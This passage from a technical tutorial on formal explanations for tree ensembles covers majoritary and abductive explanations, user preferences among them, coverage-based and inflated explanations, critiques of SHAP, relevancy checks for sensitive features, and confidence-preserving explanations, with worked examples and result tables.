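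For patient Q, two features are enough to fix two trees, but fixing all three takes all four features. For patient R, {x1, x2} fixes all three trees, while {x3, w} fixes only two. Both sets have two features, so for R a smallest explanation can fix the third tree without adding a feature.

Bounia and Setitra call k-majoritary reasons more robust. Votes beyond a bare majority would help if some trees later changed. If a set fixes 60 trees out of 99, for example, we could replace any ten of the trees and the prediction would still hold. The extra votes don't strengthen the guarantee for the present forest, because a bare majority already guarantees the prediction. This is also different from robustness in the earlier sense, which was the number of features that must change to alter the prediction.

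Finding a smallest k-majoritary reason is again NP-complete, and the same MaxSAT formulation works with a higher vote threshold. Bounia and Setitra tested it on 20 data sets, choosing k at random for each prediction. The table gives the average number of conditions for six of the data sets:

| Data set | Direct reason | Greedy majoritary | Smallest majoritary | Smallest k-majoritary | Time for smallest majoritary |
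|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 15.8 | 11.6 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 0.02 s |
| Divorce | 26.8 | 14.2 | 9.1 | 11.0 | 0.07 s |
| Heart | 61.2 | 58.4 | 25.5 | 25.8 | 2.1 s |
| Titanic | 64.1 | 59.0 | 28.1 | 29.9 | 2.6 s |
| Student (Portuguese) | 58.4 | 54.9 | 20.6 | 21.3 | 21.8 s |
| Startup | 129.1 | 122.3 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 6.6 s |

Requiring the additional votes increased the average size of a smallest reason only from 29 conditions (majoritary) to 30 (k-majoritary) over all 20 data sets, and the computation took only slightly longer.

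Starting from the direct reason, the greedy procedure reduced the average length from 66 conditions to 59, which is still about twice the length of a smallest majoritary reason. Majoritary reasons for the same prediction can evidently differ greatly in length, which makes it more plausible that the 50 attempts explain Audemard and colleagues' result.

An explanation with 29 conditions is still long, so Bounia and Setitra also relax the requirement on each tree. In a delta-probable majoritary reason, at least half the trees must each keep their vote for at least a fraction delta of the completions. This condition is much easier to check than delta-sufficiency, because we can count completions quickly in one tree but not in a forest. The explanations were considerably shorter with delta set to 70 percent.

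The threshold is a poor guide to how often the forest's prediction holds, and can understate it. Bounia and Setitra reuse the orchid forest as a model for granting loans, and give the first and fourth features as an explanation with a threshold of 75 percent. But these two features are the AXp we met above (fragrance and growth habit), so they guarantee the prediction.

Checking the trees separately can also overestimate how often the forest outputs Yes. Suppose Tree 1 votes No only when a and b are both true, Tree 2 votes No only when b is true and a is false, and Tree 3 always votes No. With no features fixed, Trees 1 and 2 each vote Yes on 75 percent of inputs. The forest needs both of their votes to output Yes, but they vote No on different inputs, so it outputs Yes on only 50 percent.

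### Listing them all

Finding one majoritary reason is easy, but a prediction can have a very large number of them. Takemura and colleagues tried to list them all with answer set programming, using the same 100-tree forests and 100-second limit as in their other tests. Their program finished for 6.4 percent of the instances and PyXAI for 0.4 percent. Their program found a single majoritary reason for 98.7 percent of the instances, and PyXAI found one for 100 percent.

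Where the answer-set program did finish, the average number of majoritary reasons per prediction ranged from about 1,400 for the German credit data to 133,000 for a data set about advertisements. These averages leave out the instances that ran out of time, which probably had even more. (They also leave us unable to compare the two programs' counts, since the programs may have finished on different instances.)

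Some of this variety is probably superficial. The answer-set rules treat the conditions as independent, and one of Takemura and colleagues' worked examples gives a majoritary reason that includes both "x1 is at most 2" and "x1 is at most 3", although the first implies the second. Removing implied conditions may therefore reduce thousands of majoritary reasons to far fewer, but neither program reports how many would remain.

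## Which explanation should be shown when there are many?

Patient Q has two abductive explanations (AXps), and either one guarantees that the forest predicts Yes. The first is blocked arteries and chest pain, and the second is poor circulation, chest pain and a weight above 75. If a program uses the deletion procedure to find just one AXp to show the doctor, the order in which it tries the features determines which one it finds.

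Real forests have far more AXps to choose from, with an average of 761 per prediction on the ionosphere data. Choosing the shortest doesn't always leave just one, because many can tie. Suppose that a classifier outputs Yes if at least one fact in each of ten pairs is true, and that all 20 facts are true of the instance. Every AXp then contains one fact from each pair, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 AXps, each with ten features. Audemard and colleagues proved that even a single decision tree can have exponentially many smallest AXps for one instance.

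Trained forests have such ties too. *On Preferred Abductive Explanations for Decision Trees and Random Forests* (2022) tried to list all the smallest majoritary reasons for each prediction. On heart-disease data, it finished the list within a minute for 236 of 250 patients, who had 42 such reasons on average.

### What the user prefers

In slides from April 2026, Audemard and colleagues point out that a doctor and a patient may need different explanations of the same prediction. The 2022 paper therefore describes four ways for users to state what they want. For Q, they could work like this:

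| What the user states | Example | Explanation for Q |
|---|---|---|
| Which features are allowed | Anything except arteries | {x2, x3, w} |
| A condition the explanation must meet | It must include arteries | {x1, x3} |
| An order of priority | Leave out arteries if at all possible | {x2, x3, w} |
| A cost for each feature | Arteries cost 3, the others 2 each | {x1, x3}, which costs 5 instead of 6 |

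A user might exclude a medical term that patients don't understand, or a feature that nobody can change, such as age. The last two rows differ because feature weights can offset each other. The order of priority favors an explanation without the arteries, however many other features it needs, but the weights make two extra features worse than including the arteries.

For majoritary reasons, the greedy deletion procedure can handle the first three kinds of preference in polynomial time. It starts with only the allowed features, tries to remove the least preferred ones first, and puts a feature back if removing it would break the user's condition. Our earlier deletion run for Q tried to remove the arteries first, which amounts to preferring not to mention them. Finding a majoritary reason with the lowest total feature weight is NP-hard, so the researchers use a MaxSAT solver for that.

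If the procedure finds no majoritary reason among the allowed features, there may still be an AXp. In the earlier two-feature forest, {x1} was an AXp but fixed only one of the three votes, so a user who allowed only x1 would get no majoritary reason.

The researchers tested the costs on forests for 22 data sets. They had no real users' preferences, so they derived costs from three substitutes. Two made the most important features cheap, as measured by SHAP scores or by the forest's own importance scores. The third made features cheap if their names were common English words, on the assumption that people understand these better. The table gives the average number of cheapest majoritary reasons for predictions where the solver listed them all within a minute:

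| Data set | All costs equal | SHAP scores | Forest's importance scores | Word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6.0 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Divorce | 41.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Heart disease | 41.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Liver patients | 54.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Startup | No list finished | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The drop is large, but almost any detailed set of costs would produce one. Any two reasons of the same size tie when all costs are equal, but two different reasons rarely have the same total when costs vary, even at random. So the experiment shows that preferences can narrow the choice to one or two explanations, but not that users would like them.

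### Examples the user already trusts

People often understand a decision by comparing it with cases they know. *On the Computation of Example-Based Abductive Explanations for Random Forests* (Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues, 2024) lets users supply reference examples whose correct class they are sure of. An explanation is k-anchored if it guarantees the prediction and matches at least k reference examples of the predicted class and none of any other class. A most anchored explanation has the largest possible k.

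Suppose Q's doctor supplies four former patients:

| Former patient | Arteries | Circulation | Chest pain | Weight | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blocked | Poor | Yes | 70 | Yes |
| B | Blocked | Good | Yes | 85 | Yes |
| C | Clear | Poor | Yes | 90 | Yes |
| D | Clear | Good | No | 70 | No |

Blocked arteries and chest pain match A and B, while poor circulation, chest pain and a weight above 75 match only C. The most anchored explanation for Q is therefore {x1, x3}, with k = 2.

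Now suppose B turned out to be healthy. The set {x1, x3} is no longer allowed, because it matches a healthy patient. Two explanations with k = 1 remain: {x2, x3, w}, which matches C, and {x1, x2, x3}, which matches A. Circulation is not needed in {x1, x2, x3} to guarantee the forest's answer, but it excludes B. A most anchored explanation therefore need not be an AXp.

The rule can also hide the forest's mistakes. In this case, the forest outputs Yes for every patient who matches {x1, x3}, so it is wrong about any who are healthy. Because the rule rejects {x1, x3}, the doctor doesn't see the explanation that would have revealed the mistake. That may suit someone who wants a convincing explanation, but not someone who is checking the model.

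Finding these explanations is also harder. The AXp that the deletion procedure finds may match few reference examples, so we may have to search through many other AXps. Audemard and colleagues prove that deciding whether a k-anchored explanation exists is Σ₂P-complete for forests when k is at least 1. This is as hard as deciding whether there is an AXp with at most a given number of features.

The algorithm uses two solver tasks. The first finds a set of features that matches enough reference examples of the right class and none of the wrong class, without considering the forest. The second checks whether the set is sufficient. If it isn't, none of its subsets can be either, so the next set must include at least one feature from outside it. If the set is sufficient, the algorithm removes any features it doesn't need, counts the matching examples and looks for an explanation that matches more.

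For Q and the original four patients, the search could go as follows:

1. The algorithm proposes {x3}, since A, B and C all had chest pain and D did not. The check fails, because a patient with chest pain but clear arteries and good circulation gets No.
2. It adds the rule that the next proposal must include x1, x2 or w, and proposes {x1, x3}. This set is sufficient and matches A and B.
3. It looks for an explanation that matches A, B and C. The only value that all three share with Q is chest pain, and the new rule already excludes {x3}. The search ends with {x1, x3}.

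The experiments used random training examples as references rather than user-chosen ones. On heart-disease data, with a fifth of the training examples as references, 98 of 100 predictions had an explanation that matched at least one reference, and the best explanation found matched 13.6 on average. The search took about six seconds. On the COMPAS data, 68 of 100 predictions had no such explanation, up from 50 when only a twentieth of the examples served as references. The COMPAS forests are often wrong, so many of their explanations probably match a defendant with the other outcome, and adding references makes such a match more likely. For forests that distinguish handwritten 3s from 8s, which test about 33,000 conditions, every search timed out at 60 seconds.

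### The widest ranges that keep the guarantee

We have been reporting Q's weight as "above 75" instead of exactly 80. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) formalizes this. An inflated AXp gives each feature of an AXp a range of values that includes the instance's own value. The prediction must be the same for all inputs within the ranges, and no range can be widened without breaking this condition.

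We can widen Q's weight from 80 to any value above 75. Including 75 would break the guarantee, because a patient with clear arteries, poor circulation, chest pain and a weight of 75 gets No.

With several ranges, widening one can prevent us from widening another. In an example adapted from Ji and Darwiche, two features, X and Y, each take the values 1, 2 and 3. The classifier outputs Yes if X is 1 and Y is at most 2, or if X is at most 2 and Y is 1. For the instance (1, 1), we can widen either feature's range to include 2, but not both, because (2, 2) gets No. One AXp can therefore have several inflated versions.

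Izza and colleagues look for the inflated AXp that covers the most inputs. To measure coverage, they take the share of each feature's possible values that its range includes and multiply these shares together. Suppose weights run from 40 to 140, so 65 percent of the possible values are above 75. Then {x1, x3} covers ½ × ½ = 25 percent of the inputs, and {x2, x3, w} covers ½ × ½ × 0.65, or about 16 percent. The most general explanation for Q is therefore {x1, x3}.

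They also define a version that uses the share of training examples in each range. If only a tenth of the patients in the data have blocked arteries and the other shares stay the same, {x1, x3} drops to 5 percent and {x2, x3, w} becomes the most general. This version still multiplies separate shares, so the result is the true proportion of matching patients only if the features are independent.

To find the largest region, the algorithm starts with the region containing all inputs and looks for a counterexample. Each time it finds one, it chooses the largest region that contains the instance but excludes all the counterexamples found so far. It stops when a region has no counterexample and returns that region.

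Izza and colleagues illustrate this with a forest of three trees that classifies Iris flowers and splits petal width at 0.75, 1.55 and 1.65. They explain why a flower with a petal width of 0.2 is classified as Setosa. The same flower with a petal width of 0.8 would be classified as Versicolor, so the range for petal width has to end at 0.75. A petal width below 0.75 is also sufficient for Setosa, because two of the three trees then vote for it.

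They tested the method on forests for 12 numerical data sets. The table gives averages for five of them, using their fastest solver for the most general explanation:

| Data set | Features | Coverage, ordinary inflated AXp | Coverage, most general | Time, ordinary | Time, most general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 9.7% | 9.9% | 0.2 s | 0.6 s |
| Banknote | 4 | 11.8% | 24.1% | 0.1 s | 21 s |
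| Liver disorders | 6 | 0.4% | 4.2% | 0.2 s | 13 s |
| Appendicitis | 7 | 5.3% | 18.4% | 0.2 s | 97 s |
| Wine | 13 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 0.3 s | 196 s |

The most general explanation often covers several times as many inputs without being much longer. On the wine data, it was shorter, with 4.3 features instead of 11.2. Izza and colleagues argue that if a person sees only one explanation, the one that covers the most inputs is the most likely to seem sensible. Their experiments measured only coverage and speed, so this claim about people remains a conjecture.

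Ji and Darwiche's general sufficient reasons also replace exact values with sets of values. The two decision trees that we compared earlier have the same AXps for Susan, but her general sufficient reasons reveal how the trees differ:

| Susan's AXp | Widened for one tree | Widened for the other tree |
|---|---|---|
| At least 55, blood type A | At least 55, type A or B | At least 55, type A or O |
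| At least 55, overweight | At least 55, overweight | At least 55, normal weight or overweight |

Ji and Darwiche don't measure size, so Susan keeps both reasons, whereas Izza and colleagues would select one. Both definitions rule out ranges that involve more features than necessary. For example, the earlier lender approves applicants with an income of at least 50,000, or with an income of at least 41,000 and a debt of at most 9,000. An applicant with an income of 60,000 and a debt of 5,000 meets both conditions, but only "income of at least 50,000" counts as a general sufficient reason, because income alone is enough. The applicant wouldn't learn that, with so little debt, an income of 41,000 would also have been enough.

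### When features are linked

Links between features, such as "age above 30" implying "age above 20", can also produce redundant explanations. Cooper and Amgoud show that excluding impossible inputs can still leave explanations that repeat each other.

In their example, a classifier outputs 1 if a person is a woman or is pregnant. Only women can be pregnant, which leaves three possible kinds of person:

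| Person | Output | Matches "woman" | Matches "pregnant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 0 | No | No |
| Woman, not pregnant | 1 | Yes | No |
| Woman, pregnant | 1 | Yes | Yes |

For a pregnant woman, "woman" and "pregnant" are both AXps under constraints, since each is sufficient and neither contains the other. But everyone who matches "pregnant" also matches "woman", so "pregnant" explains nothing that "woman" doesn't already explain.

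Cooper and Amgoud therefore compare explanations by the possible inputs they cover. A sufficient set is a coverage-based explanation if no other sufficient set covers all the same possible inputs and more. This leaves only "woman". If some patients have symptom B without symptom A, the same rule also removes the earlier superfluous explanation, in which A explained the vote of a tree that tests only B.

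The number of redundant explanations can be huge. Another of their classifiers uses only the last of n features, and a constraint makes that feature true exactly when at least ⌊n/2⌋ of the others are true. If n is 21 and all the features are true, any ten of the other 20 guarantee the output. That gives 184,756 AXps under constraints, plus the one that contains only the last feature, which is the only one left when explanations are compared by coverage.

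Coverage-based explanations may still contain redundant features, and two of them may cover the same inputs. Cooper and Amgoud define a minimal version, which has no redundant features, and a preferred version, which also keeps only one explanation from each group that covers the same inputs. All three are hard to compute. To confirm that an explanation is coverage-based, we have to show that no broader sufficient set exists. This check is Π₂P-complete. Π₂P is the counterpart of Σ₂P for questions of the form "does every choice fail in some case?".

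The PyXAI library now computes coverage-based explanations for forests. Its documentation page *Coverage Reasons* uses the example of a lender's forest in which any one of three conditions is enough for approval: income above 20,000, income above 30,000 or a permanent job. An applicant with an income of 33,000 and a permanent job has three AXps if we count each condition separately, but "income above 30,000" is redundant because "income above 20,000" covers more people.

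The other two, "income above 20,000" and "permanent job", remain because each covers applicants that the other doesn't. The library returns "permanent job" by default. The user can change this by giving an order of features, but in the example, putting either feature first produces the explanation about the other. Apparently the algorithm tries to free the first feature in the list, much as the deletion procedure does.

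A coverage-based explanation can contain many more conditions than an AXp, because a weaker statement sometimes takes more conditions to express. "Blood type is neither AB nor O" needs two conditions but covers more people than "blood type is A". For one applicant in a credit approval data set, the library's explanation contained 473 of the forest's 1,473 conditions. Translated back into features, it became a list of values or ranges for nine of the 14 features, which a person could read.

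### One explanation, all of them or what they share

These rules can reduce the number of explanations, but often more than one is left. Neither of Q's AXps covers all the patients that the other does, for instance, so both are coverage-based. What the doctor concludes about Q may depend on how much we show:

| What the doctor sees | What the doctor may conclude | What the doctor may miss |
|---|---|---|
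| Blocked arteries and chest pain | Circulation and weight don't matter | Q would still get Yes with clear arteries |
| Poor circulation, chest pain and a weight above 75 | The arteries don't matter | Q would still get Yes with good circulation or a lower weight |
| Both AXps | There are two separate grounds for Yes | Nothing, but it takes more reading |
| Only the feature they share, chest pain | Chest pain decides the matter | Some patients with chest pain get No |

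All four displays are accurate, but a doctor who saw only {x1, x3} might wrongly expect treating the arteries to change the forest's answer. Similarly, the loan applicant, if told that the permanent job guaranteed the loan, might hesitate to leave that job, although the income alone was enough.

Listing only the shared features is safe if we label them as necessary, not sufficient. Susan's AXps share only her age, but being at least 55 doesn't make her susceptible unless her blood type or weight also fits. Sometimes no feature appears in every AXp. Patient R, for whom the forest predicts No, has three AXps: no chest pain; clear arteries and good circulation; and clear arteries and a weight of at most 75. An empty list of shared features might suggest that the forest predicts No for everyone.

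We can show all the explanations if there are few of them and they can be combined. For example, Q's two AXps fit into one statement: chest pain, together with either blocked arteries or both poor circulation and a weight above 75. With hundreds of AXps, the combined statement would usually be too long to read.

A practical compromise is to show one AXp and mark which of its features are necessary, which takes one sufficiency test per feature. These tests also show whether the AXp is the only one. If all its features are necessary, any other AXp would have to contain all of them, so there can't be another. For patient P, the program could report that blocked arteries and chest pain are the only explanation. For Q, it would mark chest pain as necessary and the arteries as replaceable, so the doctor would know that other explanations exist.

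## What do these guarantees add to interpretability, and where do they stop?

With an abductive explanation (AXp), a doctor knows what the forest will output for every patient who matches the explanation. LIME, SHAP and Anchor, three widely used explanation methods, don't guarantee this.

LIME runs the model on random variations of the instance, fits a simple model to the outputs, typically a weighted sum of the features, and gives the weights as the explanation. SHAP scores each feature by how much the model's average output changes when we fix that feature at the instance's value. Anchor looks for a rule such as "if the patient has poor circulation and chest pain, the forest outputs Yes", and accepts the rule if it holds for a large enough share of sampled inputs.

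### One explanation, two predictions

Unlike an AXp, an Anchor rule can fit inputs that get different predictions, although both are lists of feature values. As we saw, poor circulation and chest pain fit both patient P, who gets Yes, and a patient with clear arteries and a weight of 70, who gets No. Huang, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Solving Explainability Queries with Quantification*, cite several earlier studies that found such conflicts in the output of informal methods.

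Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in image recognition in *Towards Abductive Latent Explanations*. They study networks that compare a photograph with prototypes, which are typical parts of training images, and present the best matches as the explanation. In their invented example, the network classifies a bird as a royal penguin, and the explanation is a royal penguin's beak with a similarity of 8. A second photograph matches that beak equally well, but it also matches an emperor penguin's beak and yellow neck patch. The total for "emperor" rises from 47 to 137 while the total for "royal" stays at 115, so the prediction changes even though the royal penguin's beak still matches.

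In a real network that distinguishes 200 species of bird using 2,000 prototypes, the ten best-matching prototypes were never enough to guarantee the prediction. Guaranteeing it took 427 on average. These figures may exaggerate the problem, because the test allows any combination of similarity scores within certain limits, including some that perhaps no photograph could produce.

### How SHAP divides the credit

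To compute a SHAP score, we fix the instance's features one at a time and record how much the average output changes when we reach feature i. The score is the average of this change over all possible orders. For n features, it is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i, and v(S) is the model's average output when we fix the features in S. For the heart-disease forest, we can code Yes as 1 and No as 0 and treat all 16 kinds of patient as equally likely. For P, v(S) is then the precision of S, which we calculated earlier for several sets. The scores are:

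| Feature | SHAP score for P | In P's AXp? |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 0.40 | Yes |
| Arteries | 0.32 | Yes |
| Circulation | 0.03 | No |
| Weight | −0.06 | No |

The scores add up to 0.69, which is the difference between P's output of 1 and the average output of 5/16. The two highest scores belong to the features in P's AXp. Circulation and weight also get scores, although neither appears in any AXp for P.

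A feature is called relevant to a prediction if it appears in at least one AXp, and irrelevant otherwise. *Explainability is Not a Game*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, argues that SHAP misleads people when it assigns importance to irrelevant features or none to relevant ones. In its main example, a college predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. The model predicts one for every honours student. Among other students, it predicts none for those who don't study arts, seven for arts students from urban households, and four for the remaining arts students.

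We want to explain the prediction of one activity for an honours student from an urban household who studies sciences. Honours status is the only AXp, but its SHAP score is exactly zero:

| Features already fixed | Average output | Average after fixing honours too | Change | Share of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17/12 | 1 | −5/12 | 1/3 |
| Household | 5/3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/6 |
| Field of study | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 | 1/6 |
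| Household and field | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 | 1/3 |

The increases and decreases cancel out. Household gets a score of 0.08 and field of study gets −0.5, although neither can affect the prediction for an honours student. If we change the predictions for arts students without honours from seven and four to three and two, honours status gets the highest score of the three features, even though nothing about honours students has changed.

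To see how common such problems are, the article checks every yes/no classifier with four yes/no features, except the two that always give the same answer. Of the eight kinds of misleading score it defines, one occurred in more than 99 percent of the classifiers, and two others in more than 55 percent. The most extreme kind, in which every relevant feature scores zero and every irrelevant feature has a nonzero score, never occurred. These are percentages of classifiers, so they don't measure the share of predictions with misleading scores. Most of these classifiers also look nothing like a forest trained on real data.

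### What SHAP's defenders reply

SHAP also has a mathematical justification. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), Shapley values are the only way to divide the credit that has four desirable properties, including that the scores add up to the right total and that a feature that never contributes gets zero. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), the zero-score property means that a feature that can't change the model's output for any input gets a score of zero, at least in the variant of SHAP that varies features independently.

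P's weight doesn't violate this property, because weight does change the forest's output for some patients. SHAP's defenders call a feature unimportant if it never affects the model's output, whereas the critics call it unimportant if it appears in no AXp for the prediction at hand. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) use "misleading" for scores that break the critics' rule.

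P's negative score for weight is also informative, because a weight of 70 makes Tree 2 vote No and so counts against the prediction. P's AXp leaves this out. The zero score in the honours example is harder to defend, because few people would expect it for the one fact that determined the answer. *Explainability is Not a Game* attributes such results partly to treating class labels as numbers.

That suggests another defence, that the examples are artificial because they treat classes as quantities. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, reply that there are arbitrarily many examples among yes/no classifiers too. Their 2026 paper adds models with continuous outputs. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) also argues that some of the failures are visible from the classifier's function alone, without using AXps.

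The 2026 paper quotes a defence of SHAP on the grounds that people have used it widely "due to its demonstrated effectiveness" and made important discoveries with it. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity can't establish rigour. They are right that popularity proves nothing about a particular score, but a method can help scientists find promising variables without guaranteeing anything about individual predictions.

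SHAP scores also depend on which inputs we average over. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example of a model that outputs x₁ − x₂² and a person whose x₂ is 4. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5, the average of x₂² is 13, so the score of x₂ is 13 − 16 = −3. If it is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the score is +12. In both cases, raising x₂ lowers the output, so this person can't tell from the sign of the score which way to change x₂. An AXp depends only on which values are possible, not on how common they are.

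### Scores based on sufficiency

Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley value formula but set v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction and to 0 otherwise. Irrelevant features then always score zero. For P, the arteries and chest pain each get one half. For Q, who differs from P only in weighing 80, chest pain gets 7/12, the arteries get 3/12, and circulation and weight get 1/12 each. These scores reflect both of Q's AXps, {x1, x3} and {x2, x3, w}, but we can't tell from the scores which features are sufficient together.

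Létoffé and colleagues compared their tool, nuSHAP, with SHAP on 11 data sets, scoring how well the two rankings agreed on the top five features from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The average agreement was between 0.05 and 0.43 for boosted trees, and zero for images of handwritten digits. They conclude that the two tools are essentially uncorrelated. That goes too far, since the average agreement was 0.84 and about 0.7 on the two data sets where they used single decision trees.

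The experiment included no random forests. nuSHAP checked sufficiency only against the inputs that SHAP had sampled, so its own scores carried no guarantee for other inputs. The experiment shows that the choice of definition matters a great deal in practice, but it doesn't show which ranking would be more useful to a doctor.

### Can a sensitive feature appear in an explanation?

An auditor may want to know whether a lender's forest relied on an applicant's gender. Finding one AXp without gender doesn't answer this, because another AXp might include it. Huang and colleagues therefore study relevancy, which is whether a feature appears in at least one AXp for the prediction. Answering "no" requires a guarantee because it rules the feature out of every AXp for that prediction.

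Deciding whether a feature t appears in any AXp is Σ₂P-complete for random forests, as hard as finding a smallest AXp, but we don't have to list all the AXps. We only need to find one sufficient set X that stops being sufficient when we remove t. Any sufficient set contains an AXp, and every AXp inside X must include t, because otherwise X would still be sufficient without t.

The algorithm repeatedly picks a set that includes t and tests it with a SAT solver, with three possible results:

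- If the set isn't sufficient, later sets must include at least one of the features it left out.
- If the set is sufficient even without t, later sets must leave out at least one of its other features.
- If the set is sufficient, but not without t, then t is relevant and the search ends.

If no sets are left to pick, t is irrelevant. Asking about weight could give these runs for P and Q:

| Set picked | Patient P | Patient Q |
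|---|---|---|
| {w} | Not sufficient | Not sufficient |
| {x3, w} | Not sufficient | Not sufficient |
| {x1, x3, w} | Sufficient, even without w | Sufficient, even without w |
| {x2, x3, w} | Not sufficient | Sufficient, but not without w |
| {x1, x2, w} | Not sufficient | – |
| Result | No sets left, so weight is irrelevant | Weight is relevant |

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on forests of 100 trees for 18 data sets, with up to 200 predictions each. The table shows six of them, with average times in seconds:

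| Data set | Features | Share of queries answered "relevant" | Average AXp size | Time for "relevant" | Time for "irrelevant" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 7 | 97% | 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Thyroid | 21 | 26% | 6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mushroom | 22 | 90% | 11 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 98% | 19 | 6.4 | 0.6 |
| Chess endgames | 36 | 71% | 11 | 0.6 | 20.5 |
| Texture | 40 | 97% | 23 | 6.9 | 62.0 |

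Every query finished, but negative answers usually took longer because the algorithm has to rule out every remaining set. On the chess data, a negative answer took 11,261 rounds on average, compared with 285 for a positive one. General-purpose solvers for formulas that combine "for some" and "for every" timed out on many of these queries, even with 20 minutes for each.

### What an auditor can conclude

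Huang and colleagues suggest that an explanation containing a sensitive feature would violate regulations. But finding that a feature is relevant, meaning that it appears in at least one AXp, is weaker evidence than it sounds. When they tested randomly chosen features, the large majority were relevant on most of the data sets. An auditor who asked about gender might get "relevant" for nearly every applicant because each prediction has so many AXps.

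A positive answer also doesn't mean that changing the feature would have changed the person's result, since the prediction may have another AXp without that feature. We can find out whether gender alone would have changed an applicant's result by changing the applicant's gender in the input and running the forest again.

A negative answer proves that the forest did not need the feature for this prediction, because any sufficient set that contains the feature stays sufficient without it. But this holds for only one person, as the different results for P and Q show. To prove that the sensitive feature is irrelevant for everyone, we would have to show that changing it alone never changes the predicted class, for any possible input.

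Even that wouldn't rule out discrimination through other features. Suppose a lender's forest approves exactly those applicants who live in the north of a city, and never tests ethnicity. The relevancy test would correctly show that ethnicity is irrelevant for every applicant, because each prediction's only AXp is the applicant's address. But if 90 percent of one ethnic group and 10 percent of another live in the north, the forest approves 90 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second.

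An auditor could ask about the address instead, but would first have to suspect that it is a proxy for ethnicity. Comparing approval rates between groups would reveal the difference directly, but this requires data about real applicants rather than a proof about the forest. One variant of SHAP can also detect such links because it averages over the applicants who share the fixed features. Fixing ethnicity changes the likely address and therefore the average output, so ethnicity can get a nonzero score even though the forest never tests it. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* notes that the most common SHAP software uses the other variant, which would give ethnicity a score of zero.

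### A proof about the model, not the patient

An AXp guarantees what the forest will output, but it doesn't guarantee that the output is correct. It can help reveal the forest's mistakes, because a cardiologist can judge whether the rule makes medical sense.

The guarantee also doesn't identify causes. P's prediction would change to No without chest pain, but the forest may use chest pain because it is a sign of disease. A strong painkiller could therefore change the prediction without treating P's heart. A doctor choosing a treatment needs evidence about which treatments help.

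The guarantee also covers inputs that may never occur, which can make explanations longer than necessary. Known constraints on the features reduce this problem. In *Leveraging Association Rules for Better Predictions and Better Explanations*, Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues (2025) extract further constraints from the data. They look for rules that have no exceptions among the recorded examples, such as a link between age and type of employment, and require an explanation to hold only for inputs that obey these rules. In the best cases, the explanations became more than 96 percent shorter.

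They also correct the forest where it contradicts a rule about the class that has had no exceptions, which slightly improved its accuracy on 12 of 13 data sets. As with any constraint, a rule may fail for the next person, so a careful user would want to see the rules that an explanation depends on.

### Keeping the confidence as well as the class

All three trees vote Yes for Q. If we fix only blocked arteries and chest pain, the forest still outputs Yes, but the vote can fall to 2 to 1. The same is true of Q's other AXp. A doctor might trust a unanimous vote more than a split one, and an AXp doesn't distinguish between them.

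*Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, June 2026) computes, for each AXp, the lowest confidence the model can have on any input that matches it. The models are boosted trees, which add up the trees' outputs to get a score, S. The model's confidence in the positive class is 1/(1 + e^(−S)), so a score of 0 means 50 percent and a score of 3 means 95 percent.

Their method also finds explanations that keep the confidence above a chosen level. It uses the usual deletion procedure, but replaces the check for a class change with a check on confidence. After we remove a feature, the solver finds the lowest confidence among inputs that match the remaining features, and we put the feature back if that confidence is too low. One pass over the features is enough, because fixing more features can never lower this minimum.

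For each of four data sets, they explained 100 predictions of each class. The table shows average results for the positive class. In the last two columns, every matching input must keep at least 75 percent of the original score:

| Data set | Features | Model's confidence | Confidence an AXp guarantees | AXp size | Confidence the longer explanation guarantees | Its size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
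| MAGIC (telescope data) | 10 | 84% | 59% | 3.5 | 81% | 5.3 |
| Adult (income) | 14 | 87% | 58% | 4.9 | 84% | 6.7 |
| Mushroom | 22 | 99% | 62% | 3.3 | 99% | 8.0 |
| Spambase (email) | 57 | 92% | 52% | 13.3 | 89% | 19.1 |

The ordinary AXps often guaranteed little more than the class. On the email data, the model's confidence averaged 92 percent, but an AXp also covered inputs where it was close to 50 percent. Restoring most of the confidence took about two extra features for the income data and six for the email data. For 1 to 34 percent of predictions, depending on the data set and class, the researchers found an explanation of the same size with a higher minimum confidence.

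Chagas and colleagues expect the approach to work for other models that provide confidence scores. For a random forest, the natural equivalent is the smallest lead in the vote, which the MaxSAT methods described earlier compute. But a model can be 99 percent confident in a wrong prediction, and the longer explanation would then guarantee that level of confidence without making the prediction right.

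### When a correct explanation is too long

The longest AXps in Huang and colleagues' experiments averaged 23 features, and the sonar predictions described earlier needed about 36. If people can hold only about seven items in short-term memory, many of these explanations are too long to use as they stand. Soria and colleagues concede that it "would be dishonest" to call an explanation with hundreds of prototypes interpretable. Their explanations were longest for the predictions that most needed explaining, averaging 673 prototypes when the network was wrong and 306 when it was right.

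The length of an explanation may also matter legally. Soria and colleagues point to Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role of a high-risk AI system. They think this right makes correctness essential, but a list of 36 measurements could be correct and still be unclear to the person who receives it.

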